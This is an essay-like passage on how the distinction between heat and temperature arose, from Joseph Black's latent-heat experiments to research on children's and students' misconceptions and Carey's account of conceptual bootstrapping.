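So the heat that melts a pound of ice would raise a pound of water by 140 °F. The nineteenth-century historian of science William Whewell gives a slightly different account, in which a pound of ice took twenty times as long as a pound of ice-cold water to become seven degrees warmer, which also gives 140. In a fuller version, the ice took 21 times as long, so it absorbed enough heat to warm the same weight of water by 147 degrees. Subtracting the 8 degrees by which the melted ice had warmed leaves 139.

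The calculation assumes that the ice and the water took in heat at the same rate, which is doubtful. Black knew that heat flows faster when the difference in temperature is larger. The hall was at 47 °F and the ice stayed at 32 while it melted, a constant difference of 15 degrees. The water warmed from 33 to 40, so its difference from the air fell from 14 degrees to 7. If the rate of flow had been exactly proportional to this difference, the ice would have taken in heat about one and a half times as fast as the water, and the answer would have been around 200 instead of 140. The modern figure is about 143.5. Presumably some other difference between the two vessels offset the error, so the experiment on its own would not have been a good reason to accept 140.

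Black's other method needed no clock. He mixed equal weights of ice at 32 °F and boiling water at 212 °F, and the mixture came to 50 °F. If the ice had behaved like very cold water, the result would have been 122. The boiling water had lost 162 degrees, and the melted ice was only 18 degrees warmer than it had been as ice:

(212 − 50) − (50 − 32) = 162 − 18 = 144 °F

Black also put a lump of ice into an equal weight of water at 176 °F and got water just ready to freeze. The warm water had lost 144 degrees, and the ice had melted without getting warmer. Mixing takes minutes, so the result doesn't depend on a steady flow of heat from the air over ten hours, though it does depend on how much heat the vessel absorbs. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, their agreement to within about 4 degrees is much better evidence than either result alone.

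Güémez, Fiolhais and Fiolhais (2002), in *Revisiting Black's Experiments on the Latent Heats of Water*, repeated the mixing experiment in a glass vessel wrapped in Styrofoam. After allowing for the heat the vessel absorbed, they got a latent heat between 332 and 338 joules per gram, compared with an accepted value of 333.9. Black's figures give 334.

In a variant of the experiment, the water contains a little sea salt and starts at 166 or 170 °F, and the mixture ends up colder than the ice was. This must have seemed absurd to anyone who thought only in degrees, and Black remarked that it puzzled people who did not know the general fact. Latent heat makes it less puzzling, because salt lets the ice go on melting below 32 °F and the melting takes heat from the mixture.

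Steam was harder to measure. Black needed a fire that gave heat steadily, and he was encouraged when a distiller told him that, with his furnace in good order, he could predict an hour's output to the pint. He put water at 50 °F in flat-bottomed tin vessels on a red-hot iron plate. It began to boil after 4 minutes and had boiled away after another 20. In the first 4 minutes the water had gained 162 degrees, so in 20 minutes it should have taken in five times as much:

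162 × 5 = 810 °F

The modern value is about 970. Güémez and colleagues' repetition of the experiment suggests that heat escaping from the vessel doesn't explain why Black's figure was too low. Using an electric hotplate and Black's way of calculating, they got between 2,700 and 3,000 joules per gram, above the accepted 2,261. Correcting for lost heat lowered their figures. Black's figure, which comes to 1,881, was already too low, and the same correction would lower it further. Güémez and colleagues had trouble judging when the water started to boil and when the last of it had gone, and an error of this sort may better explain Black's result. The result was still good enough to be useful. James Watt, who made instruments for the university, had been astonished at how much cold water it took to condense the steam in a model engine, and Black was able to tell him why.

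### Whether equal degrees mean equal heat

All these calculations assume that a one-degree rise takes the same amount of heat near freezing as near boiling. This doesn't follow from thermometer readings, which measure only how far a liquid has expanded. Black compared the thermometer to a string hung with weights, which the second pound stretches less than the first. Mercury might similarly expand less with a second equal amount of heat than with the first.

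Investigators tested whether equal degrees on a mercury thermometer stand for equal amounts of heat by mixing equal amounts of hot and cold water. A pound of the mixture should contain an amount of heat halfway between the amounts in a pound of the hot water and a pound of the cold. If the thermometer also reads halfway between the two starting temperatures, equal degrees do stand for equal amounts of heat, at least over that range. If mercury expanded more for each unit of heat when it was already hot, the mixture would read below the halfway mark. Black made the test in 1760 and found mercury reliable. Brook Taylor, an English mathematician, had done so before him, and others did later. Some other liquids failed the test.

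The test works only if no heat disappears in the mixing, and it shows only that mercury expands in proportion to the heat that water absorbs. This was enough for Black, because he expressed quantities of heat as the number of degrees they would warm an equal weight of water.

Only someone who distinguishes heat from temperature can ask whether equal degrees stand for equal amounts of heat. According to Black, the question seems never to have occurred to Boerhaave, and Martine paid it very little attention. But after making his own test, Black learned that Robert Boyle, Edmond Halley, Newton and several others had given opinions or raised doubts about it.

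### Cavendish and Wilcke

Henry Cavendish, the English natural philosopher, did much the same work in private at about the same time as Black or slightly later. His notes on heat, from about 1764 and 1765, name only Martine among earlier investigators. He too began by checking the thermometer with mixtures of hot and cold water, and he stated the rule that they should follow. If a weight H of hot water at temperature h is mixed with a weight C of cold water at temperature c, the temperature m of the mixture should satisfy

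(h − c) : (m − c) = (H + C) : H

For nine cups of water at 90 degrees and one cup at 40, the rule gives 85. McCarthy thought nobody could reach that answer with a single muddled notion of heat. Cavendish said only that the rule was reasonable to suppose, and he used his experiments to test it.

Cavendish then tried mercury and water, and found that 31.35 pounds of mercury had the same heating effect as one pound of water. The modern figure is about 30. Fahrenheit's proportion, which Black used in his lectures, would make it about 20, so Cavendish's result was much more accurate. He went on to test alcohol, sulphuric acid, sand, iron filings, glass, marble, charcoal and other materials. This procedure, which came to be called the method of mixtures, gives the specific heat of a material from the amounts mixed and the temperatures before and after. Watt, Black and Black's assistant William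 Irvine were using it in Scotland in the same years.

Cavendish also measured latent heat. When he poured melted spermaceti, a wax from sperm whales, into cold water, it gave out enough heat to warm an equal weight of water by about 93 degrees. He calculated that 26 of those degrees came from the wax cooling and the other 67 from it hardening. He published none of this at the time, and it had little influence.

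Johan Carl Wilcke, a Swedish physicist, independently discovered the latent heat of melting ice by mixing snow with water. Fenby dates this to almost twenty years after Black. Wilcke also did experiments on specific heat, which Black called valuable in his lectures and recommended to students. Wilcke's independent discovery suggests that by then anyone who measured mixtures carefully could have distinguished the quantity of heat from its intensity.

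### How much of the distinction was Black's

The standard history of these discoveries is *The Discovery of Specific and Latent Heats* (1935), by Douglas McKie and Niels Heathcote, who credit Black with distinguishing heat from temperature. Fenby cites the book for the physicist E. N. da C. Andrade's remark that the modern science of heat began "when a really clear distinction was made between heat and temperature". Textbooks make stronger claims. Semat and Katz (1958), for example, write that before about 1750 people thought bodies at equal temperatures contained equal amounts of heat, and that Black was the first to distinguish heat from temperature clearly.

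The textbook version is unfair to Boerhaave, who seems to have had two concepts and a false law connecting them rather than a single undifferentiated concept. He held that equal *volumes* at the same temperature contain equal heat, so two cubic feet of gold would contain twice as much as one. He therefore treated heat as a quantity that adds up, and the thermometer reading, which does not, as a measure of how densely the heat was packed. Those who supposed that the heat needed to warm a body by a degree was proportional to its weight also seem to have had two concepts, although this is Black's report of their view, and he may have put it more clearly than they did.

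Black's biography, which is more careful than the textbooks, says that he was not the first to notice the distinction but was the first to see its importance and use it systematically. Le Moyne College makes a similar point about specific heat, saying that others had realised that materials differ in their capacity for heat, but Black's account mattered because it was clear and well documented. This seems right. Some people before Black had an idea of an amount of heat, but they tied it to the thermometer reading by a fixed rule about volume or weight and, like Martine, could confuse the two without noticing. Black showed that no such rule holds, and that in melting and boiling the amount of heat can change a great deal while the reading stays the same. McKie and Heathcote's claim is right if it means that Black put the distinction to regular use, but wrong if it means that nobody before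 him had thought of heat as an amount.

### A distinction that outlived its theory

Black cautiously preferred to think of heat as a substance. He called the theory of a younger colleague, Dr. Cleghorn, the most probable. It described heat as a subtle fluid whose particles repel one another and are attracted to ordinary matter. The main alternative was that heat is a rapid trembling of a body's own particles. Black said he could not see how trembling would explain even the simpler effects of heat. He also pointed out that hammering makes soft iron very hot but does not do the same to springy steel.

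Thinking of heat as a substance probably made the distinction easier to draw. People expect the total amount of a substance to stay the same when it moves, and Black's reasoning about mercury depends on this. His vocabulary also fits the idea of a substance. A body has a capacity for heat much as a jug has a capacity for water, and heat can be hidden in melted ice as an ingredient is hidden in a mixture. Fenby quotes Black as saying that ice united with a certain quantity of heat is water, and that water united with more heat is steam.

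Even in the 1760s, the distinction between the quantity and intensity of heat did not require the theory that heat is a substance. Cavendish believed that heat was the vibration of particles, but he measured the same two quantities. He avoided the phrase "latent heat" for years because it suggested a substance, and said instead that freezing generates heat. The calculations required the assumption that the total quantity of heat stays the same when bodies exchange it, which supporters of both theories generally accepted.

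People could also disagree about why heat becomes latent without giving up the distinction between heat and temperature. Irvine thought that melting ice absorbs heat because water has a larger capacity for heat than ice, so it needs more heat to be at the same temperature, as a wider jug needs more water to fill it to the same level. He denied that any heat combines with the ice. His theory implied that one could calculate the temperature at which a body would contain no heat. Two of its supporters put this at roughly −1,400 and −1,500°F, whereas the modern figure is about −460°F. Irvine was wrong, but he and his opponents both needed the two concepts to make their arguments.

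In 1783 the French chemist Antoine Lavoisier and the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described an instrument that measured heat by the weight of ice it melted. They put a hot object, a chemical reaction or a live guinea pig inside a jacket of ice and weighed the water that ran out. The ice stayed at its melting point, so a thermometer in it would have shown no change. Lavoisier and Laplace said, as Black had, that one could measure heat without deciding what it was. De Oliveira notes in *Elementary Concepts and Fundamental Laws of the Theory of Heat* that the name "caloric", for the fluid that heat was supposed to be, came only in 1787, after the discovery of specific and latent heat.

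In the 1820s the French engineer Sadi Carnot based a theory of steam engines on the same distinction. He compared caloric flowing from hot to cold with water flowing downhill through a mill. The quantity of caloric corresponded to the amount of water, and the difference in temperature to the height of the fall. The physicist Michael Fowler points out that Carnot drew many correct conclusions from this comparison, including that the work obtainable from a given amount of heat depends on the drop in temperature. Carnot needed separate concepts of heat and temperature to state this result.

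By the middle of the nineteenth century, physicists had given up caloric. Friction produces heat for as long as the rubbing continues, so the total quantity of heat is not fixed. The conservation of energy replaced the conservation of heat. Black's measurements remained valid because melting ice and mixing liquids involve almost no work, so the heat lost by the warmer body almost equals the heat gained by the colder one. In 1847 James Joule suggested that latent heat goes into pulling particles apart against their attraction, which explains how a body can take in energy without getting hotter.

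Norsen argues that a concept can keep its identity while the theory around it changes. This is fairly convincing for temperature but harder to defend for quantity of heat, because physicists now use two concepts, internal energy and heat in the modern sense, where Black used one.

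## What children and school students take heat and temperature to be

Unlike the Experimenters, school students today have thermometers that agree with one another, separate words for heat and temperature, and teachers who know the difference. Many students still make mistakes about heat that Black would have corrected. Since the 1970s, researchers have interviewed students about heat and temperature, set them written problems, and asked them what happens when someone mixes cups of water.

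Most of this evidence concerns schoolchildren and adolescents, with much less about preschoolers. *Family Conversations About Heat and Temperature* (Luce and Callanan, 2020) cites three interview studies for the claim that children under six treat heat and cold as two substances that objects can contain. But the youngest child in Erickson's study was six, and Clough and Driver studied secondary school students, so only the third study, Albert's 1978 interviews, could support the claim. Lewis and Linn (1994) found that adults, and even a few scientists, also had problems explaining everyday thermal events.

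### The words that young children hear

To find out what very young children hear about heat, Luce and Callanan searched recordings of 66 children's everyday conversations and of 51 parents reading a wordless picture book about a snowman with their children. Nearly all the children were between two and five. The recordings contained 2,138 remarks with a word such as "hot", "cold" or "warm", but only 49 with the word "heat", which the children used seven times. Parents spoke of heat as a substance 29 of the 42 times they used the word, as in "we got no heat". The other 13 times, they talked loosely about something warming up.

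Most of the remarks simply called something hot or cold, usually something that would not stay that way, such as food. While families were preparing a meal, two in three remarks were about something warming or cooling. Once they sat down to eat, nine in ten were about how hot or cold the food was.

A four-year-old has probably heard a lot about how hot things are, but almost nothing about amounts of heat. In English, "hot" and "cold" are also a matching pair, which does little to suggest that cold is only a lack of heat. A child who starts from this could easily have a single concept that doesn't separate heat from temperature, or no concept of an amount of heat at all. However, Luce and Callanan recorded talk and did not test what the children understood.

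### What students say in interviews

The preschoolers in Albert's study tended to answer as if hot and cold were fixed properties of objects. Erickson's 1979 study covered 12 Canadian children aged 6 to 13. He interested each child in a task, then asked about it without a fixed list of questions, using the child's own words where he could. According to Sözbilir's *A Review of Selected Literature on Students' Misconceptions of Heat and Temperature* (2003), the main confusion was a belief in two types of heat, "hot heat" and "cold heat". Children also described heat as a substance, like air or steam, that could flow into and out of things.

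A year later Erickson tested these ideas with 276 pupils in the fifth, seventh and ninth grades in British Columbia. They watched a demonstration and then rated explanations of it. Some explanations used moving particles, some treated heat as a fluid, and some came from what children had said in interviews. The pupils rated the fluid explanations highest, but these may not be the explanations they would have offered themselves.

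More than half of a group of 76 twelve-year-olds thought that a large ice cube has a lower temperature than a small one. This is wrong, but a large cube does take more heat to melt and will cool a drink more. Someone who did not distinguish heat from temperature would make this mistake. The children may instead have had no particular idea about heat, and simply expected more of one thing to go with more of another.

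Older students have many of the same ideas. Clough and Driver (1985), in *Secondary students' conceptions of the conduction of heat*, interviewed 84 students in three age groups and found that ideas common among the younger students persisted among the older ones. In the mid-1980s, Brook and colleagues gave seven written questions to 300 fifteen-year-olds. Some answered that heat and temperature are the same, some that heat and cold are opposite fluids, and some that certain substances are naturally colder than others. These students followed a transfer of heat more easily when it changed a temperature than when it didn't, as in melting. Black distinguished heat from temperature most clearly in cases where the temperature didn't change.

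In Germany, Duit and Kesidou interviewed 14 students aged 15 and 16 who had studied physics for four years. About 80% thought that a hot body and a cold body in contact would not end up at the same temperature. The students usually explained what happens by the properties of only one of the two bodies, such as its hotness or its ability to give off heat. Some said that the cold body attracts heat until the heat and the cold have neutralised each other.

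In a follow-up with 34 students of the same age, Kesidou and Duit asked what kind of quantity the students took heat to be. Sözbilir reports that 53% thought temperature could be measured but did not think heat could be. About 30% treated heat as an extensive quantity, and some of them said that temperature is the amount of heat in a body. A few thought that temperature passes from one body to another and that the degrees show how much of it has moved.

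These students seem to have understood heat and temperature in different ways, which an average over 34 students hides. Those who could measure temperature but not heat may have had no concept of quantity of heat. Those who called temperature the amount of heat in a body may have had a single concept for what physicists treat as two quantities. Some students held that two bodies at the same temperature must contain the same heat. They may have had both concepts but connected them by a false law, much like Boerhaave's.

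### Temperature as the measure of heat

After her work with Carey on the Experimenters, Wiser interviewed secondary school students. She concluded that they, too, have a single concept of heat, centred on how hot a thing is, and take temperature to be the measure of it. Wiser (1995), in *Use of History of Science to Understand and Remedy Students' Misconceptions*, describes this as a naïve theory with its own explanations. Students think sources give off heat spontaneously, because "it is in their nature to make other objects warm", so they see no need to explain the exchange of heat. Some of them know that an object left in contact with a source will reach the source's temperature, but they treat this as an isolated fact and do not build on it.

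A student can say that temperature measures heat without having Wiser's theory in mind. In *Temperature is measuring the heat of something*, Keith Taber, a specialist in science education, interviews Bill, a boy in his first year of secondary school. When Taber asks whether heat and temperature are the same thing, Bill answers with the words of the title. He also says that heat "can be measured and changed", and that heat and temperature are related but not quite the same. Taber suspects that Bill's answer expressed a vague idea in everyday language rather than a firm belief that temperature gives the amount of heat.

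Taber's caution seems right, and it applies to a lot of interview evidence. Bill's sentence does not show whether he lacks one of the two concepts, has both, or has a single concept in their place. It would have helped to ask him whether a cup or a bathtub of water at the same temperature would melt more ice.

### Mixing cups of water

Sidney Strauss, Ruth Stavy and their colleagues in Tel Aviv gave children problems of this more concrete kind. They tested 200 children aged three and a half to thirteen and a half, 20 in each of ten age groups. Strauss describes the work in a chapter of *Regressions in Mental Development* (Bever, 1982).

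In the mixing task, three cups held cold water at the same temperature. The experimenter poured two of them into an empty fourth cup and asked the child to compare the mixture with the third cup. In other tasks, candles heated either equal amounts of water over different numbers of candles or different amounts over the same number. The percentages of children who answered correctly were as follows.

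| Age | More candles, same water | Same candles, more water | Mixing water at one temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90 | 0 | 65 |
| 5 | 100 | 5 | 35 |
| 6 | 100 | 0 | 15 |
| 7 | 100 | 5 | 50 |
| 8 | 100 | 25 | 30 |
| 9 | 100 | 60 | 55 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | 55 |
| 11 | 100 | 60 | 85 |
| 12 | 95 | 90 | 85 |
| 13 | 100 | 100 | 80 |

On the mixing task, four-year-olds did better than six-year-olds, and performance improved only gradually after that. The four-year-olds who answered correctly said that it was the same water as before, or that the experimenter had only poured it. Every child who answered wrongly gave the amount of water as the reason, saying, for example, that the cup with more water must be colder. The oldest children, like the four-year-olds, mostly said that it was the same water, though some added that the amount made no difference.

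In the middle stage, Strauss's children thought that more water was colder water. They did not add temperatures together, though people sometimes describe the stage that way. Children might add temperatures when the problem is given in numbers. A child could know that cold water poured into cold water stays cold and still expect two cups at 10 degrees to make water at 20 degrees. Stavy and Berkovitz (1980), in *Cognitive Conflict as a Basis for Teaching Quantitative Aspects*, designed exercises around this kind of conflict between what children know about temperature in words and what they do with it in numbers.

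The four-year-olds' success is weaker evidence than the six-year-olds' failure. With 20 children in a group, 65% is 13 children. Strauss notes that there were effectively only two possible answers, same or different, and guessing would give 13 or more correct answers about one time in eight. The four-year-olds' reasons suggest that they were not just guessing, but the percentage alone would not show it. Only three of the 20 six-year-olds were right, and guessing would give a result that low about once in 800 tries. So six-year-olds do believe that the amount of water matters, but it is less clear that four-year-olds understand that it doesn't, because they may never have considered the amount.

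Strauss attributes the dip to interference from a rule children learn, that more of one thing produces more of another. For a while, this rule overrides the simpler idea that the water is the same. This can't be the full explanation, because 90% of the four-year-olds already used such a rule for candles. Something else must lead children of five and six to start applying it to the amount of water.

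The second candle task matters most for the history of heat. A candle gives off heat at a fairly steady rate, so two cups over equal numbers of candles receive about the same quantity of heat, and the fuller cup warms up less. Black used a clock in much the same way. Hardly any children under eight got this right, and by thirteen all of them did. Yet many fifteen-year-olds in the interview studies could not tell heat from temperature. Evidently, someone can know that a full kettle takes longer to boil, which is part of the concept of quantity of heat, without having the whole concept.

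### Students beside the Experimenters

Wiser and Carey think that students and the Experimenters had much the same theory, and there are good parallels. The German students who explained an exchange of heat by the properties of one body were reasoning about a source and a recipient, as the Experimenters did. The children Erickson studied, with their idea of cold heat, treated cold as an agent in its own right, as the Experimenters did when they measured the force of freezing. Students who think that temperature can be measured, and that heat can be strong or weak but not counted, have a concept much like the Experimenters' degree of heat.

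The students' ideas about cold only loosely match the academy's. The academy left open what cold is, and Borelli held that it was only an absence of heat atoms. The students' idea that heat and cold neutralise each other is perhaps closer to the seventeenth-century meaning of "temperature", a blend of two opposites. Their ideas about ice cubes also have a partial match. The academy used 500 pounds of ice to test whether cold would reflect from a mirror, presumably expecting more ice to have a stronger effect, but its members did not say that a large block of ice is colder than a small one.

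Students also differ greatly from the experimenters in Florence. They grow up with thermometers and weather forecasts, and meet temperature as a number long before they study physics. They also pick up words from adults. Bill could say that heat gives particles the energy to spread out, which no one in Florence could have said, but it is hard to know how much he meant by it. Students' answers therefore contain pieces of modern physics that they may only half understand, and an interviewer can mistake these for the student's own theory.

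The Experimenters also chose their own questions, and they apparently did not ask about the temperature of a measured mixture. Researchers choose the questions for students, and they pick exactly the problems that can't be answered correctly with a single concept of heat and temperature. This may explain some of the confusion in students' answers. The Experimenters might have sounded confused too if they had been asked the same questions.

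### A theory, many small intuitions, or the wrong kind of thing

Researchers disagree about why students answer as they do. Carey and Wiser think students have a coherent theory that differs from the physicist's. In their view, the theory's concepts depend on one another, so students cannot replace one and keep the rest, and they cannot reach the physicist's theory by making small corrections to their own.

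Andrea diSessa, who studies how people learn physics, thinks people's intuitive ideas about it are too loosely organised to be called a "theory". In his view, called knowledge in pieces, people have hundreds or thousands of small intuitions about how things work, which he calls phenomenological primitives, or p-prims. One is that more effort brings a greater result, and another is that things out of balance tend to return to balance. People do not hold them as universal laws, so diSessa thinks it is a mistake to call them true or false. Each works well in some situations and badly in others, and features of the situation bring one or another to mind.

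A third explanation, from the cognitive psychologist Michelene Chi, is that students put heat in the wrong basic category, treating it as a substance when it is a process that emerges from the motions of many molecules at once. In a 1995 study, Slotta, Chi and a colleague asked ninth-graders and trained physicists about problems such as hot coffee in a sealed Styrofoam cup and in a sealed ceramic mug. The ninth-graders more often spoke of heat as something that gets trapped or moves from place to place, while the physicists more often spoke of a transfer of energy. Chi later added that when students think of heat as a process, they picture a simple one in which one thing acts on another.

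Chi's account fits the history poorly. Black preferred to think of heat as a substance, and this seems to have helped him separate it from temperature. DiSessa raises the related objection that physicists today also talk about energy as if it were a substance that flows. In physics textbooks, a system absorbs heat or gives it off. Treating heat as a substance may well make molecular motion harder to understand, but it does not explain why a student would confuse heat with temperature, and it might even prevent that confusion.

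### Six students and a glass of cold milk

DiSessa (2017), in *Conceptual Change in a Microcosm*, tests all three accounts on one classroom episode. Six students in the early years of high school spent three one-hour sessions on how things warm up or cool down to the temperature of their surroundings. The teachers wanted them to arrive at Newton's law of cooling:

dT/dt = k(T_room − T)

Here T is the temperature of the object, T_room is the temperature around it, and k is a constant for that object. The left side is how fast the object's temperature is changing. Suppose milk at 5 °C stands in a room at 25 °C, and k is 0.02 per minute. The milk warms by 0.4 degrees a minute at first, by 0.2 when it has reached 15 °C, and by only 0.04 at 23 °C, so its temperature climbs steeply and then levels off.

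The students had not been taught Newton's law. On the first day they discussed the milk, drew graphs of how they thought it would warm, and measured the temperature of water in test tubes standing in warmer or colder baths. Seven minutes into the second day, the teacher asked why the temperature changes quickly at first and slowly later. A student diSessa calls W answered that liquids "like to be in an equilibrium", and that when they are far from it "they sort of freak out" and work harder to get there, then calm down and drift as they get closer. The class laughed, but soon agreed that this was the best explanation they had. Later they stopped talking about freaking out and said that the difference in temperature drives the rate of change, which is Newton's law.

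According to diSessa, W began with the intuition that things out of balance return to balance more and more slowly. This intuition involves no agent, and people who use it usually don't look for one. When W described the water as freaking out, he made it an agent, which brought in the intuition that more effort gives a greater result. He then matched the effort to the difference in temperature, and the result to the speed of the change. Another student, R, had already said that the hot water was "shocked", but in her version the cold bath acted on the hot water, and this did not lead to the law.

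If this is right, it is a problem for Chi's view that thinking of one thing as acting on another keeps students from understanding how temperatures even out. These students succeeded by using that way of thinking, and they dropped it without difficulty once they no longer needed it.

The episode is weaker evidence against Carey and Wiser's view than diSessa suggests. He points out that W described both liquids as freaking out, which no source-recipient theory would allow, and that in the two classes he analysed most closely, only one student, who was not in W's class, clearly showed the theory. He also argues that the students made a minor idea, the evening out of temperatures, central to their thinking within about an hour. These are fair points against the claim that every student starts from the same tidy theory. But on the first day W had said that the milk and the room were battling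 and that "the stronger one affects the weaker one more". This is close to the Experimenters' idea of strength, although W had both sides fighting.

More importantly, the students never used the concept of heat. DiSessa says so himself. Their law relates temperatures to temperatures, and everything about quantity of heat is hidden in the constant k. Physicists unpack it by saying that heat enters the milk at a rate h(T_room − T), where h depends on the surface of the glass, and that the milk needs an amount of heat mc for each degree, so that

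k = h / mc

If the amount of milk doubles and h stays the same, k is halved. A student can apply Newton's law to one glass of milk without knowing why this happens. So the students could have learned the law while still treating heat and temperature as one concept, and we can't tell from the episode whether they did.

This case is also a single success that diSessa picked from several classes. His own project designed the lesson, and he analysed the case with his own theory. He acknowledges that a single case can show that a way of learning is possible but not that it is common, and he says his data suggest it is rare. *The Construction of Causal Schemes* (diSessa, 2014), the original study, describes a second class that built its own equally stable but incorrect explanation.

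### What would tell the explanations apart

Students' contradictions alone cannot decide between Carey and Wiser's view and diSessa's. Carey and Wiser would expect some inconsistency, because someone with an undifferentiated concept will slide between temperature and quantity of heat. A contradiction counts against them when the question stays the same and only the setting changes. Luce and Callanan describe an example from a study by Douglas Clark, in which an eighth-grader said that wood and metal objects would be at the same temperature in a hot trunk but at different temperatures in a hot oven. Both questions are about temperature, so sliding between temperature and quantity of heat cannot explain the difference.

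A defender of the source-recipient theory could reply that an oven is a source of heat and a trunk is not. That may be true, but it is easy to offer such an explanation after seeing the students' answers. To test the theory, researchers would need to write down what it implies for a list of new situations, and then see whether individual students answer that way. Wiser warns that questions from outside the theory's domain will produce inconsistent answers, which is reasonable, since Newton's laws don't apply to everything either. DiSessa objects that the researcher then decides what belongs to the domain, even though the students themselves bring in ideas from mechanics or from their own experience of trying hard. Settling the domain before the interviews would partly address both concerns.

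The closest thing to a direct test examined children's ideas of force rather than heat. Ioannides and Vosniadou reported in 2002 that these ideas were largely coherent, but diSessa and two colleagues got very different results in a near-replication. A third team then applied both groups' scoring methods to students in five countries. DiSessa says its findings agreed with his, but he is a party to the dispute.

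Children may call a large ice cube colder than a small one because they have one concept for heat and temperature, or because they are using a general intuition that more goes with more. Only the second explanation predicts similar mistakes about things other than heat. Strauss reports that children's judgments of sweetness follow the same curve as their judgments of temperature, with early success, a dip and a recovery. That favours the general intuition, at least for young children, although a child might also fail to distinguish how much sugar there is from how sweet the water tastes.

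One could test Chi's account by comparing students who talk about heat as a substance with students who don't. If she is right about why students confuse heat with temperature, the first group should do worse on problems such as the iron nail and the tub of water. Black's example suggests that this group might do better.

The accounts also differ over how learning should go. If the concepts depend on one another, as Carey and Wiser say, a student who starts to think of heat as an amount should change her answers about mixing, melting and insulation at about the same time. If diSessa is right, she may change them one by one, in no fixed order. To find out which happens, researchers would have to follow the same students closely while they learn. diSessa looked for studies of this kind in work by Carey, Wiser, Chi and others, and found none. He also believes that students who have worked out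 the law of cooling will then learn about heat more easily, but says he cannot yet demonstrate it.

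## How a learner reaches a concept she cannot yet express

Some students develop separate concepts of heat and temperature, but it is not obvious how. If people learn by forming hypotheses and testing them against evidence, as is commonly held, a learner has to state each hypothesis in concepts she already has. A student with a single concept for heat and temperature cannot form, and so cannot test, the idea that melting ice takes in heat while its temperature stays the same. Carey, in *Cognitive Science and Science Education*, describes the same problem as a paradox for teachers. To understand a lesson, students must connect it with what they already think, which is what the lesson aims to replace.

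The philosopher Jerry Fodor concluded from this puzzle that most concepts with a simple word of their own, such as "dog", must be innate. The Oxford English Dictionary has more than half a million such concepts. Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, sets out his argument in three premises. The first is that all learning consists of confirming hypotheses. The second is that a learner can form a hypothesis about a new concept only by using logic to combine concepts she already has. The third is that most concepts with a simple word of their own are not combinations of other concepts. It follows that nobody learns these concepts.

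Carey accepts the third premise for most words but rejects the other two. She offers bootstrapping as a way of learning that does not fit those two.

### Learning to count

Carey's main example of bootstrapping, which she names after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, is how small children learn to count. Middle-class American children can recite the first few number words, pointing to one thing at a time, shortly after they turn two. They take another one and a half to two years to understand how counting gives the number of things. At first a child knows only what "one" means, and uses the other number words to mean roughly "some". Seven to nine months later she learns what "two" means, then "three", and then "four".

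According to Carey, children of this age have three ways of dealing with number, none of which can represent exactly seven. They have a rough sense of quantity, which cannot distinguish 10 things from 11. They can hold up to three or four objects in memory, with one mental symbol for each. They also know some grammar, such as "a", "some" and the plural.

The child first learns the list of number words by heart, as placeholders. She knows their order and says one word for each thing she counts, but otherwise "one, two, three, four" means no more to her than "a, b, c, d". She then partially interprets the first few words by matching them to groups small enough to hold in memory. When she counts three biscuits, she finishes on "three", the word she already uses for a group of that size. This coincidence leads her to draw an analogy between the order of the words and the order of groups that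 grow by one thing at a time. Finally, she makes an inductive leap and takes the match to hold for the rest of her list, so that if "seven" comes after "six", seven things are six things and one more.

Adult scientists go through the process more deliberately. They check whether their analogies are useful, and they use thought experiments and limiting cases, in which they push a quantity to an extreme to see what follows.

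The evidence that children change in this way is fairly strong. A child who can fetch exactly five things on request can usually also say how many things a group has after one is added, and a child who fails one such task fails the others. Adults without counting words, such as the Pirahã of the Amazon, show no sign of representing larger numbers exactly.

It is less certain that children reach such concepts by bootstrapping. In 2012 Steven Piantadosi and colleagues wrote a computer program that learned the words "one" to "ten" as Fodor's premises require. It combined 15 basic concepts into more than 11,000 hypotheses, tested them against examples, and went through much the same stages as children. Carey objects that the program started with powerful logic, which nobody has shown toddlers to have. It also had ready-made symbols for one, two, three and four, whereas she thinks a child grasps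 these numbers only implicitly until she learns the words for them. Carey also asks how a child would know which 15 concepts to use.

Her best evidence against the program comes from Alex, an African grey parrot trained by Irene Pepperberg. Alex could already use "one" to "six" for groups of those sizes, although Pepperberg had taught him the words out of order. She then taught him to name the printed numerals 7 and 8, which took about a year. After that, he learned within a few hours that 6 is smaller than 7 and 7 is smaller than 8. Nobody had shown him seven things and called them seven, but he gave the right word the first time an experimenter showed him seven treats and asked how many there were. When experimenters named a number and asked which group had that many, he was right 11 times out of 12.

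The program could not have done this, because it learns from groups paired with words. Alex, a single bird with 30 years of training, is weak evidence about toddlers, but he does show that an animal can work out what a symbol means from its place among other symbols. Carey admits that Alex's inference was unjustified, since nothing he had learned ruled out "seven" meaning nine. Bootstrapping can lead a learner to a new concept, but it doesn't guarantee that the concept is the right one.

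### Weight and density

Carey's closest parallel in childhood to heat and temperature is weight and density, which are also an extensive and an intensive quantity. The parallel is imperfect because Wiser's students centred their concept on how hot a thing is, which is intensive, while young children centre theirs on how heavy a thing feels in the hand, which is closer to the extensive quantity.

Smith and colleagues found that even three-year-olds distinguish size from weight. They also tested the same 78 children on density without using the word. They first gave the children pairs of steel and aluminium pieces of equal size, so that the children could feel that steel is heavier for its size. Then they wrapped ten new pieces in yellow paper and asked the children to sort them into a steel family and an aluminium family. The smallest steel piece weighed 72 grams and the largest aluminium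 piece weighed 300, so a child who went by weight alone would put some pieces in the wrong family.

In a second task, the child held a small steel piece and a large aluminium piece and said which was steel. This takes some reasoning. If the steel weighs 72 grams and the aluminium 263, the aluminium is 3.7 times as heavy but has more than ten times the volume, so it is too light for its size to be steel. In a third task, the children saw cylinders of wood, aluminium and brass and were asked whether one was made of "a heavier kind of stuff". Based on all three tasks, the children fell into these groups.

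| Age | Weight alone, or no clear pattern | Mixture of weight and density | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 0 |
| 6–7 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| 8–9 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

Children in the middle column took size into account for some pieces and ignored it for others. Smith and colleagues conclude that the youngest children have no concept of density, five- to seven-year-olds have a single concept covering weight and density, and the oldest have two concepts. The trend is clear, although half of the three- and four-year-olds also gave mixed answers.

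A child who has separate concepts of weight and density but finds it hard to correct for size could give mixed answers. She would sometimes answer by weight when asked about density, but she would have no reason to make the opposite mistake. Eleven children seemed to make it when Smith and colleagues asked which of two cylinders was heavier. Density influenced their answers, and some picked a small dense cylinder that was actually lighter. Eight of the eleven had given mixed answers in the density tasks. This is what one would expect if the children had a single concept, but eleven is a small sample, and small dense objects tend to feel heavier than they are, which may have misled some of them.

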